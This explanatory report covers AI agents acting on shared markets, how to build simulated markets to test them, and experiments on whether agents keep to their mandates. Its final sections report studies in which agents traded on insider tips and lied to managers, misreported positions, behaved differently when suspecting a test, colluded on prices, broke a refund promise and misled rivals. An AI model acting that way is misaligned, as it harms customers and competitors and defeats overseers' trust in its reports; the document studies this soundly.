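# Trust, alignment and fairness when AI agents act on shared markets

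## What happens when AI agents act for people on the same market

An AI agent is software that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. People and firms have begun to use agents to book hotels, set prices in online shops, haggle with suppliers and manage share portfolios. These jobs take place on shared markets, where each user's prices and opportunities depend on what everyone else does. Booking a room leaves one fewer for other guests, and selling a large block of shares lowers the price for the next seller. When many agents use the same market, each can do its own job well while together they push prices up or all sell into a falling market, and people who never used an agent may bear part of the cost.

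### Agents, principals and mandates

Current agents run on large language models (LLMs), which developers train to predict text and which can also reason in words and use tools. A model on its own only produces text, so other software turns it into an agent by running a loop. The software gives the model a goal, a description of the situation and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a connection to an exchange. The model writes the next step, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's text, and the loop repeats until the job is finished or the software reaches a limit on time or spending. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in the speech *Agents of change* (2026) that AI systems created content on request around the start of the decade, that developers explicitly trained them to reason through requests from late 2024,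 and that they can now chain actions together on their own.

An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. The agent's mandate is what the principal has authorised it to do, and within what limits. A traveller might tell an agent to book two nights in Lisbon, near the conference centre, for at most £150 a night, and to charge a particular card. The mandate includes the price ceiling and the card. It arguably also includes some things the traveller never wrote down but would take for granted, such as not lying to the hotel. Much of the difficulty in testing agents comes from this unwritten part.

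Delegation means giving an agent a task and the authority to carry it out, and agents can also delegate to one another. The traveller delegates the booking to an agent, which might pass the search for rooms to a second agent that specialises in hotels while keeping control of the card. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer, hypothetical chain. Agent A asks a robot, B, to do a physical job near B and offers to pay for the time and energy. Before accepting, B pays a third agent, C, for a summary of where other robots are, so it can judge whether the price is fair and whether a different job would pay better. The three agents may have three different principals, and the person who wanted the job done may never hear of C. Researchers call a group of agents whose actions affect one another a multi-agent system, whether one owner runs them all or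 many do.

### Four kinds of market

Four kinds of market recur in experiments on agents. They differ mainly in how a price comes about.

In the simplest market setting, sellers post prices and buyers either accept or refuse them. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs each of them £20, and one charges £30 and the other £32. The second shop's pricing agent can undercut the first shop, match its price or stay at £32, and the best choice depends on how the first shop's agent will respond the next day. Researchers use this setting to look for tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication.

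Stock exchanges use an order book, a running list of offers to buy and to sell at stated prices. Say the book shows 100 shares for sale at £10.00 and another 300 at £10.03. An agent that wants 200 shares at once buys 100 at each price and pays £10.015 on average. The lowest price on offer is then £10.03, and this change in the market price is the order's price impact.

In other marketplaces, agents have to find a trading partner and bargain. A buyer's agent may pay up to £300 for a used bicycle, and the seller's agent may accept anything from £220. The £80 difference is the surplus, or the total gain from the trade, and the price determines only how the two sides split it. At £240, the buyer gains £60 and the seller £20. Bargaining can also cover more than price. In another scenario that Tomašev and colleagues describe, two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same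 date. One user cares most about the beach and the other about public transport. One assistant gives way in return for a payment, which it can then spend on a request that matters more to its own user.

An automated market maker, a design common in cryptocurrency trading, lets agents trade with a pool of two assets instead of with another trader. A formula sets the price from the amounts in the pool. One widely used rule keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If a pool holds 100 tokens and £10,000, the product is 1,000,000 and the starting price is £100 a token. An agent that buys 10 tokens leaves 90, so the pool must then hold 1,000,000 ÷ 90, or about £11,111. Ignoring fees, the agent pays £1,111, or about £111 a token. If a second agent then buys 10 tokens, the pool must hold 1,000,000 ÷ 80, or £12,500, so that agent pays £1,389 for the same quantity because it arrived second, even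 if the two agents are otherwise identical.

### Trust, alignment and fairness

Trust between agents on a market depends on whether one agent can rely on what another says and on its authority to act. An agent that offers a discount in a hotel's name may have no power to grant it, or no connection with the hotel. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system as a whole, considered a version of this problem in November 2026. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. The committee also found that it is not settled who is liable, or who pays compensation, when an automated transaction turns out badly. Some institutions have already restricted automated access by third parties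 to their customers' accounts.

Alignment concerns whether agents serve their principals and respect the market's rules, two demands that can conflict. An agent told to maximise a shop's profit may settle on a high price that a rival's agent matches, which serves the shop but harms its customers. An agent can also fail its principal by overspending or by pursuing a goal slightly different from the one it was given. Breeden suggested that trading agents' objectives might drift from their original goals or from those of public policy, and that either kind of drift could worsen volatility when markets are already under stress.

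Fairness concerns how gains and losses fall on users, rivals and bystanders. If success only means reaching a deal, any price from £220 to £300 counts as a success in the bicycle example, but a seller whose agent always settles near £220 does badly over a year of trading. Tomašev and colleagues point to early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They expect this advantage to be larger than the one better-equipped people already have, because agents can bargain much more often. That prediction is a conjecture about markets that do not yet exist at scale. Bystanders are easier to overlook than users because no agent's instructions mention them. They include a saver whose pension fund holds the shares that agents are selling and a shopper who pays the going price for a kettle.

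### Why testing each agent alone is not enough

Suppose twenty investors each hold 1,000 shares of the same company, and each has an agent instructed to sell everything if the price falls to £98. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every sale of 1,000 shares lowers the price by 50p.

A tester who examines one agent sees it do well. The price reaches £98, the agent sells at once, and the price falls to £97.50 during the sale. The investor receives an average of £97.75 a share, losing £250 to price impact. If the tester repeats this for all twenty agents and adds up the losses, the predicted total is £5,000.

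On the shared market, all twenty agents sell at the same time. The price falls by £10, to £88, and the investors receive an average of £93 a share. Their combined loss to price impact is £100,000, twenty times the loss predicted from the separate tests. The gap grows with the number of agents selling, because each sale lowers the price for all the others. No agent makes a mistake or breaks a rule. Anyone else who has to sell that afternoon also loses money.

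Rerunning the single-agent test with a steeper fall in the price would give a better estimate of the loss, but only if the tester already knew what the other nineteen agents would do. The result depends heavily on small differences in their selling thresholds. If the thresholds are £1 apart (£98, £97, £96 and so on), the first sale takes the price to £97.50 and triggers no others. If they are 50p apart, each sale triggers the next, and the price again ends at £88. A tester cannot tell which of these markets an agent is in by observing that agent alone. Agents that share an underlying model, or that read the same news, might end up with similar thresholds without anyone intending it. This is one way in which correlated errors, mistakes that several agents make in the same direction at the same time, could arise.

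The Financial Policy Committee's assessment follows the same reasoning. Business Quarter reports the committee's concern that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave institutions and regulators less time to respond, even where each system operates as intended. The "flash crash" of 2010, which Tomašev and colleagues cite, is a partial precedent. Researchers commonly attribute this sudden and severe market collapse to interactions among automated trading programs. Those programs were far simpler than LLM agents, so the crash is better evidence that fast automated markets can fail collectively than of how LLM agents would behave. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, adds that recent incidents have illustrated how difficult it is to align and control both individual agents and the dynamics among several.

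### How far deployment has gone

The most detailed figures come from finance in the United Kingdom. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the fourth survey of its kind, which the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents. A firm could report more than one level of autonomy, so the shares of firms at each level overlap.

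| Level of autonomy | What the agent may do | Share of full-survey firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Inform a decision that a person makes | 80% | 84 |
| Action within restrictions | Carry out actions under predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Conditional autonomy | Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Broad autonomy | Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

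The headline figure of 80% is therefore weak evidence about shared markets. An agent that only advises a person does not trade, and DIGIT reports that the most widely deployed types were for office productivity and coding. No more than 9% of firms were using agents, or planned to use them in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. The sample is also small, the firms reported on themselves, and the two regulators presented the results as evidence about the participants only. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating claims of AI adoption skeptically, partly because the field has no clear definition on which to base a count.

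Figures from elsewhere are less precise but show a similar pattern. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises a global survey in which over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents and around 21% had moved beyond pilots. Burges Salmon thinks most of this 21% are probably financial technology companies using agents for narrow, repeatable tasks.

Large trading firms have been cautious. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of Financial Times reporting, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the institutions that do not let AI decide trades on its own. Breeden likewise found that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and warned that this could change quickly. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that human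 traders expect slower change, because they believe the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships will keep them in work for a while. Traders have a stake in that forecast, but the survey's 9% ceiling supports it for at least the next year.

The survey's findings on oversight may trouble people who test these systems more than its findings on autonomy. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of such third-party systems, according to 凤凰网, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. Nearly all firms in the full survey had a firm-wide AI policy, but DIGIT reports that only around half did ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews.

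Shopping may bring large numbers of agents onto shared markets sooner than trading does. In December 2025, The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* reported that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were working with the FCA to prepare trials with retail customers. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, on AI in retail finance, describes the regulator's central challenge as enabling delegation while managing autonomy. In June 2026, Breeden still described shopping agents as mainly making recommendations, with people completing the purchase. Technology firms, payment systems and merchants were already working to automate that last step, so that a person could ask an agent to book a holiday or refill the fridge and have it pay. Breeden expected the biggest open issues to include how users securely authorise an agent, especially for several transactions, and who is liable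 when a purchase is mistaken or fraudulent.

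## Building a simulated market in which to test agents

A simulated market is a software market with set rules, in which agents can trade without harming anyone. Its main advantage is that a tester can rerun the same events with one condition changed, which nobody can do on a real exchange. In the earlier example of twenty investors whose agents sell when the price falls, a tester could rerun the afternoon with selling thresholds 50p apart and then £1 apart, and see which version collapses. However, the tester has to invent the market, and an unlucky choice of rules can change the result more than changing the agents would.

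Economists have built simulated markets for decades. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) traces them to artificial stock markets of the 1990s, whose traders followed or learned simple rules. Some later versions mixed traders who chase trends with traders who estimate what an asset is worth, and these markets reproduced features of real prices, such as frequent extreme moves and turbulent periods that cluster.

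### The market's rules, and one round by hand

The choice of rules depends on what the tester wants to find out. Tests for tacit collusion mostly use a repeated pricing game in which sellers post prices, while Magentic Marketplace has buying agents deal with competing sellers. To study crashes, a tester needs a market in which orders move the price, and a single equation is enough for that. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use this one in a simulation built at MIT to look for correlated errors:

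new price = old price + impact parameter × net orders ÷ number of agents

Net orders are the units that agents buy minus the units they sell. Suppose ten agents trade at a price of £100. Eight buy 2 units each and two sell 2 units each, so net orders are 16 − 4 = 12, or 1.2 per agent. With an impact parameter of 1, the price rises to £101.20. In a thin market, where few others are ready to trade, the same orders move the price further, and a parameter of 5 raises it to £106. In a deep market with a parameter of 0.2, the price rises only to £100.24.

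Over several rounds, the parameter can determine whether the market is stable. Suppose the asset is worth £110, and each agent buys 0.2 units for every pound the price is below that value and sells 0.2 units for every pound it is above. At £100, each agent buys 2 units.

| Impact parameter | Price after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £102.00 | £103.60 | £104.88 |
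| 5 | £110.00 | £110.00 | £110.00 |
| 12 | £124.00 | £90.40 | £137.44 |

Each round multiplies the gap between price and value by 1 − 0.2 × the parameter, so when the parameter exceeds 10, each swing is wider than the last. The agents are the same in all three rows, so a tester who tries only one value of the parameter learns little about whether they stabilize a market. Testers should report results for a range of values.

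Dividing by the number of agents is a less obvious choice. Under this rule, twenty agents move the price no further than two agents would if each agent sells 2 units. That suits a market in which a fixed sum of money is split among more and more agents. If each new agent brings new money, as the twenty investors did, the division hides the crowding that the tester is looking for.

An order book takes more work to build, but it makes market depth an outcome of the simulation, because traders can withdraw their offers. In the order-book simulator of *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026), price falls grew mainly through market makers, the traders who post standing offers to buy and sell. *EvoMarket* (2026), a simulator of the Chinese stock market, offers one check on realism. It plots limit orders from a run with 1.27 million recorded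 orders by size and by distance from the market price, and shows that both vary widely. A simulated market could pass that check and still respond wrongly to a large sale. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls for a stricter check, in which testers calibrate the simulated price response against real trades of a relevant size.

### What each agent sees

In the MIT simulation, each agent sees the current price, a short price history, its own cash and holdings, and an imprecise estimate of the asset's value. It responds with buy, sell or hold and a whole number of units. Giving agents so few inputs makes it easier to trace an action to its cause. To also study herding, where agents follow one another, the tester needs to give them some information about what the others are doing.

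The wording and layout of the information agents receive matter as well as its content. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day cryptocurrency market in which 3,505 agents traded their users' real money. In tests before the launch, a sentence about the 2.3% trading fee was in the eighth paragraph of the agents' instructions, and 3% of their reasoning records mentioned it. When the team moved the same sentence to the first paragraph, the share rose to 74%. On the group's next platform, agents saw a list of the three assets that had risen most. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents bought assets just inside that list 1.75 times as often as assets just outside it. A simulation that presents information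 differently from the real product therefore tests a somewhat different agent. Shuffling the order of items between runs at least shows how much of the behaviour comes from the display.

### Who else trades

Ross and colleagues start with a market with no intelligence in it, made up only of random traders whose orders average out to zero. They then replace these traders with LLM agents in steps of 20 percentage points until only LLM agents remain, so that they can link any change in the market to the agents' share of it.

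Traders that follow fixed rules serve as a control group for the LLM agents, because the tester knows exactly what they will do. They also reproduce forces found in real markets. The Bitcoin simulator uses 100 traders of four types: trend followers, random traders, market makers and contrarians. The contrarians buy after deep falls, which is why prices recover from a crash. Without them, any agent that sells in a falling market would look more dangerous than it is.

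The tester must also decide whether the LLM agents should all run on one model. Markets of identical agents are easier to interpret, but a tester could not have used them to predict the results of *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), which put 15 LLMs into a simulated asset market. Price bubbles sometimes formed in mixed populations even though only a minority of the models tended to produce them. The more advanced models adapted their forecasts to the other agents' behaviour, which could raise their profits at the expense of simpler models and could also make prices more volatile.

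### Rounds, shocks and repeated runs

A run has to be long enough for prices to settle, respond to a shock and settle again. The MIT simulation lasts 100 rounds. The asset's true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 in round 33 and drops to 90 in round 66. One shock in each direction helps to distinguish agents that track the value from agents that tend to buy regardless of it. Other tests might use false news or the sudden departure of a market maker.

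The biggest weakness of simulations with LLM agents is usually that they are run too few times. Ross and colleagues ran each condition three or five times, which is enough to estimate an average but not to study rare events. If a market crashes in 5% of runs, five runs will include no crash 77% of the time. The Bitcoin simulator was run 500 times, enough to expect about 25 such crashes, but its traders are ordinary code, which needs very little compute.

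LLM agents are more expensive than rule-following traders. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded trading situations through several models. This cost $8.25 with Qwen3.7-Plus and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5, or about 2 cents and 49 cents a decision. At those prices, one run of ten agents over 100 rounds costs roughly $20 or $490, and 500 runs cost $10,000 or $245,000. A sensible compromise is to explore many settings with rule-following traders and then run LLM agents only on the few that look dangerous.

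Repeating tests also matters because an LLM often decides differently when it faces the same situation twice. In a version of the replay that forced every model to trade, Barton and colleagues repeated each situation three times. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, and two Qwen3.7 models did so in 90–95%. The group also compared agents with the same instructions and found a spread of about $3,500 in their results, so it now treats any smaller difference between two designs as noise. Other testers can easily run this check by entering the same agent twice under two names.

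### The benchmark

In a simulation, the tester sets the asset's true value and so can measure how far the price is from it. In the round worked above, with a true value of £110, this error falls from £10 to £8.80. Ross and colleagues average the error over a run and compare it with the error in a market of random traders. A simple rule to buy below the true value and sell above it would also do better than random trading, so rule-following traders make a more demanding comparison. In pricing games the usual benchmark is the competitive price, and in bargaining it is the largest surplus the two sides could have shared. An agent's profit is a poor substitute for any of these because it may come entirely from other people's losses.

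### Project Logos

In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, launched a project with the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank to build a simulated market. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), LLM agents will act as portfolio managers, and the team will compare their decisions with those of rule-based managers under controlled conditions. The partners are concerned that firms relying on the same few models may start to make the same decisions. They plan to study how the LLM managers interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints over time, and which conditions make decisions more or less correlated.

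The project's poster, BIS's *Project Logos*, adds stress tests and trials of interventions that might change the agents' behaviour. Both documents describe plans and contain no results. The planned outputs are a proof of concept and a report.

The comparison with rule-based managers looks like the most valuable part of the design. Rule-based managers can also sell all at once, as the twenty investors' agents did, so a crash among LLM managers would not by itself show that language models caused it. The difference between the two groups would be better evidence.

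### Replaying past prices

Testers can avoid inventing a market by using real prices, in one of three ways.

| Method | Do prices respond to the agents? | Could the model remember the outcome? | Can the tester rerun the same events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated market | Yes, by the tester's rule | No, if the prices are invented | Yes |
| Replay of past prices (backtesting) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Imaginary money at live prices (paper trading) | No | No | No |
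| Real money | Yes | No | No |

Backtesting is cheap and uses real prices. But past prices do not move when the agent trades, so a backtest cannot show a crash that agents cause. With LLMs, there is also the problem that the model may have learned during training what happened next. In *The Memorization Problem*, one of the studies surveyed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models recalled exact index levels and returns from before their training cutoff but none from after it. Telling the models not to use this knowledge did not stop the recall, and hiding company names and dates did not reliably help, because models worked them out from small clues. In another study in the survey, a model that read earnings calls from 2019 named COVID-19 as a risk.

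The effect on measured performance can be large. *Profit Mirage*, also covered by Ren and colleagues, found that the Sharpe ratios of LLM trading agents (return above that of a safe asset, divided by how much returns fluctuate) fell by 51–62% after the models' training cutoff. Xu and colleagues caution that market conditions also change after a cutoff, so a decline alone does not prove that memory produced the earlier profits. A cleaner comparison uses models trained only on text published before the test period. One such model, ChronoGPT-Instruct, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, while two models trained without that limit reached 1.53 and 1.76. Ren and colleagues read this as evidence that at least 54–62% of the apparent skill was genuine. The size of the bias seems to vary by task, and testers have to check it for each model and period.

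The simplest remedy is to test only on events after the cutoff. Vendors' stated cutoffs are not exact, but for the 2026 models in *HindsightBench* the real cutoffs were three to six months earlier than stated, which makes the stated dates safe to use. With a new model, though, this leaves only a few months of usable history.

Xu and colleagues checked 18 published studies for six threats, including model memory. They found no study that fully dealt with the timing of information, model memory, the choice of assets, trading costs or the selection of a favourable configuration. Of the 16 studies to which the memory question applied, 11 disclosed nothing relevant, and seven of 14 reported nothing on trading costs. Only four studies reported separate outcomes for at least two kinds of market period according to the paper's text, or six according to its table.

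*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) gives more favourable counts. Of 80 systems, 50 reported a data split that respected time order, 48 some control for assets that drop out of the market, 47 explicit trading costs and 47 rules for how orders are carried out. The two reviews are compatible because Xia and colleagues checked whether a study reported a safeguard, whereas Xu and colleagues checked whether the safeguard was complete in every experiment. Xu and colleagues also picked their 18 studies by hand, so their counts do not estimate rates for the whole field. Even by the looser standard, about two in five systems did not report explicit trading costs.

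Costs can change the conclusion of a test. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents, a system in which several LLM agents share the work of a trading firm. The reproduction's Sharpe ratio on five stocks over a year was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

Choosing the best of many attempts is just as misleading. Four prompts and three memory settings make 12 configurations. If none has any skill and each has an independent 50% chance of beating the market, the chance that at least one does is over 99.9%. FinMem, an early trading agent, used whichever risk setting had earned the most during the test itself. To avoid this bias, the tester has to choose the configuration on one period and score it on another. Running the winner five more times on the same period does not remove it.

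### Paper trading and real money

Paper trading solves the memory problem because nobody knows the outcome when the agent decides. The agents in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) traded this way with a $100,000 practice account on 102 days between April and September 2026. Prices, timing and rejected orders were real, but the agents' orders had no effect on the market.

Practice accounts can also make agents' results look better than they would be in a real market. Most trades on Barton and colleagues' second platform were simulated. The software filled every order at the current price, however large the order, and closed losing positions made with borrowed money about twice as late as the real exchange would have. The agents still lost about $217,000 in total over seven weeks, and they would probably have done worse in real trading.

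The best-known trial with real money is Alpha Arena, run by the AI lab Nof1. In its first season, six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency contracts for 17 days in October and November 2025. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Max gained 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 5%, while the other four lost heavily. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%, but the final balance in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* implies 59%.

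In a second run that followed within weeks, eight models traded tokens tied to US technology stocks under four sets of conditions. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable and that the combined portfolio lost about a third of its money. Given the same instructions, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. The blog Flat Circle compared 11 such contests and found that the median model made a profit in only two. According to Sina, Nof1's next season had not begun by late November 2026.

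These results are weaker evidence of trading skill than the headlines suggest. Each contest covers a single stretch of prices, and the first season allowed borrowing of up to 20 times the stake, which magnifies the effect of luck. Sina also notes that that season had no benchmark for holding bitcoin over the same days. The models are now a year old, although Barton and colleagues found no measurable difference in decision quality between Claude Fable 5 and two cheaper models when they replayed their 416 situations in June 2026.

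Accounts of $10,000 on a large exchange also barely move prices, so Alpha Arena provides little evidence about how agents affect a shared market. DX Terminal Pro provides more, because only agents could place ordinary trades there. The median account ended with 49.2% of its starting value, and 16.2% of accounts made a profit. Users still collectively withdrew 92% of the cryptocurrency they had deposited, which suggests that much of the money moved from most users to a few.

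Live evidence also makes it hard to establish that an agent made the decisions. Public transaction records show what an account did but not who or what initiated it. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveyed cryptocurrency investment agents and found that the vast majority did not trade autonomously.

### Simulated people who are too easy to deal with

In tests of shopping and bargaining, another LLM often plays the customer or the seller. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a comparison of 31 such simulators with 451 real participants over 165 tasks, in which many of the simulators were too polite and forgiving. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), Seshadri and colleagues found that agents' success rates on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which LLM played the customer. Compared with real people, simulated customers made agents look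 worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so testers cannot correct for the difference by subtracting a constant.

A trading simulation has the equivalent fault when its traders never react. Ross and colleagues list strategic adaptation among the features of real markets that their simulation lacks. If a scripted seller doesn't adapt to a buyer's agent that accepts every first offer, that agent will look safe. Testers can reduce this risk by including some opponents that learn, and by checking whether the result holds when a different model plays them.

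### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may also behave differently because it suspects that the market is simulated. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that, in a simulated market, Claude agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water at $3. Claude also indicated that it knew it was in a simulation. It might have treated real customers better, in which case the test overstated the danger.

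By contrast, in the simulated robot tasks of *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it voiced suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models showed the same pattern. If market agents behave the same way, simulations will understate how often they misbehave once deployed. However, the evidence is only a correlation, and suspicion did not change outcomes systematically. In one episode, the model noted that it was probably in a test, guessed that it was expected to take the unsafe action, and took it.

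Some giveaways are easy to remove. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated habitat, where agents in early runs noticed clocks that started at zero and crew members with placeholder names. After the developers corrected such details, words like "simulation" appeared in only three reports across 672 episodes. *Trilemma* (2026) found that agents recognised a simulated environment mostly by a clock that advanced with each of their actions. It counts this separately from suspicion of a test, because an agent can notice an odd clock and still believe the people and data are real. Agents may well recognise a simulated market in the same way if it opens at exactly 100 and moves only when they act.

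To measure how often agents voice suspicion, *Propensity Inference* (2026) used GPT-5 to label a random sample of transcripts yes, no or unsure. Searching for keywords takes less compute but produces many false alarms. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) searched 1,680 runs this way, and most hits were ordinary language about the task. Neither method can detect suspicion that a model does not write down, so finding none is weak evidence that the agent believed the market was real. Where logs from live use exist, comparing them with the simulated runs is a better check because it relies on what the agent did in both settings.

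## Testing whether an agent keeps to its mandate when breaking it pays

Most days on a market offer an agent no good opportunity to cheat, so a clean record is weak evidence of what it would do if one came along. In a simulated market, a tester can create the opportunity by giving one agent a lawful goal, such as growing a client's portfolio, and a chance to profit by breaking a rule. The tester then runs the scenario many times and varies the pressure, for example by having a manager threaten to close the desk or by changing the chance of getting caught. The software records both what the agent does and what it tells its principal, because an agent that admits a breach is easier to correct than one that hides it.

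### Why the test needs a version without pressure

Suppose an agent may put at most 10% of a fund into any one company, and it exceeds the limit in 30 of 100 runs after its manager threatens to shut it down. If it also exceeds the limit in 28 of 100 runs without any threat, the threat explains almost none of the breaches, and the cause may be as simple as bad arithmetic. The number of runs also matters, because with 100 runs the margin of error on a rate near 30% is about 9 percentage points either way.

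A control is useful only if it differs from the test case in one respect. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) puts an agent in charge of a bank's silver trading and has a rival bank's agent ask it to help push the price down. Each experiment adds one form of pressure to its comparison case and keeps the market and the agent's instructions fixed. The study ran 260 episodes this way, plus 30 controls.

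A second kind of control removes the reward for cheating. *Language–Action Decoupling* (Zhang, Febbo and Saini, 2026) simulated a trading firm in which two traders reported their positions to a manager who could not check them. The simulator recorded the true positions, so false reports could be identified without anyone's judgment. In one version, a fixed rule set the traders' budgets according to what they had actually done, so lying gained them nothing. They still misreported in 23 of 1,200 decisions. When the manager instead divided the money based on their reports, they misreported in only 4 of 1,200. The 23 false reports were therefore probably mistakes, though a tester who had seen only that version might have called them lies.

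The firm's founder also applied five levels of pressure, the lowest being indifference about which trader led. In the first version, any pressure raised the share of decisions in which a trader withheld useful information from 1.7% to 6.1%. In the second, the rates were 3.3% without pressure and 4.1% with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

Zhang and colleagues' results for the manager show why testers should record actions as well as words. Only 0.3% of the manager's messages threatened to take money away. Yet when the founder attached consequences to performance, the average gap between the two traders' budgets rose from 0.55 to 0.85, out of a total of 2.0. Much of that increase came from one pressure level, so its size is uncertain.

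### The insider-trading experiment and its successors

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes the best-known test of this kind. GPT-4 played Alpha, an automated trader at a fictional firm that needed better results. Alpha then received a tip about a merger that was not yet public. Trading on such a tip is illegal. Alpha had to decide whether to trade and then explain its decision to its manager, Amy, and the prompt did not instruct it to lie.

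According to a summary by Ren and colleagues, GPT-4 traded on the tip in most runs and usually hid the real reason from Amy. The strongest instruction against illegal trading cut the rate to nearly zero.

Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, reran the scenario on seven models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. They combined four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, with five kinds of pressure, and ran each combination 100 times per model, for a total of 14,000 single-agent runs. The agent traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. It hid the reason in 90.8% of the reports that followed such a trade, and when the manager then asked directly, it kept up the deception 96.5% of the time. The agent therefore traded, concealed the reason and then denied it in 31.0% of all runs, the product of these rates. The same behaviour can be reported as 97% or 31%, depending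 on whether the denominator is only the runs in which the agent had already traded and hidden the reason, or all runs.

Instructions strongly affected how often the agent made the illegal trade. Under what Onyame and colleagues call existential pressure, it did so in 10% of runs with ethical instructions, 32% with neutral ones, 46% when told to maximise profit and 77% with ruthless ones. Rates also varied widely between models, from 14.7% for the larger DeepSeek model to 59.7% for the larger Gemma model. The larger DeepSeek model made the trade less often than the smaller one, but the larger Gemma model made it more often, so size had no consistent effect.

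Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading. This reduced the share of runs in which a single agent made an insider trade, concealed it and then denied it from 31% to 16%. A further stage, in which a smaller honest model guided each model's own answers, reduced the share to 6%.

A false report does not prove that the model was trying to mislead. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, that system will trade on the tip and deny it. LLM output also depends on chance, because software usually picks each word at random from the options the model rates as likely. In a simpler test with a factual record, about one answer in five was false in cases where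 this random selection could still produce the false answer. In most of the tested cases, the model had given the true answer a higher probability.

Shkolnikov therefore measured how strongly two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, preferred each possible answer before one was randomly chosen. The question was whether Alpha had received non-public information. Amy already knew about the tip in one version but not in the other. When she did not know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. This difference is better evidence of deception than a false report alone, because the two versions differed only in whether the lie could work. But the effect shrank to 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen when the question was phrased negatively, so a tester should try several wordings.

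These results show that GPT-4 was not the only model to behave this way. They cannot be used to measure a trend since 2023, because the models, instructions and scoring all differ.

### Running a vending machine for a year

The insider-trading scenario involves only a few decisions. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs tested whether agents could run a simple business over thousands of them. The agent started with $500 and a simulated vending machine, and paid a daily fee of $2. It had to find suppliers by email, order stock, set prices and collect the takings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task, but its worst run ended at $476 with no sales.

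The second version lasts a simulated year and, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, adds adversarial suppliers. In its competitive form, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run one machine each (*AutoVend*, 2026). They can email, trade with and pay one another. Developers now include such results in system cards, which report tests of a new model. The *Andon Labs* web page about the company's role in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview quotes the Arena prompt, which threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. Running the same contest without that threat would show how much of the misconduct the threat caused.

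Claude Opus 4.6 ended its year with $8,017, against $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for ChatGPT 5.2. There was plenty of misconduct. TechRadar reports that Claude promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then decided not to pay. In the Arena, besides agreeing on the price of water as described earlier, Claude sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it, according to Futurism.

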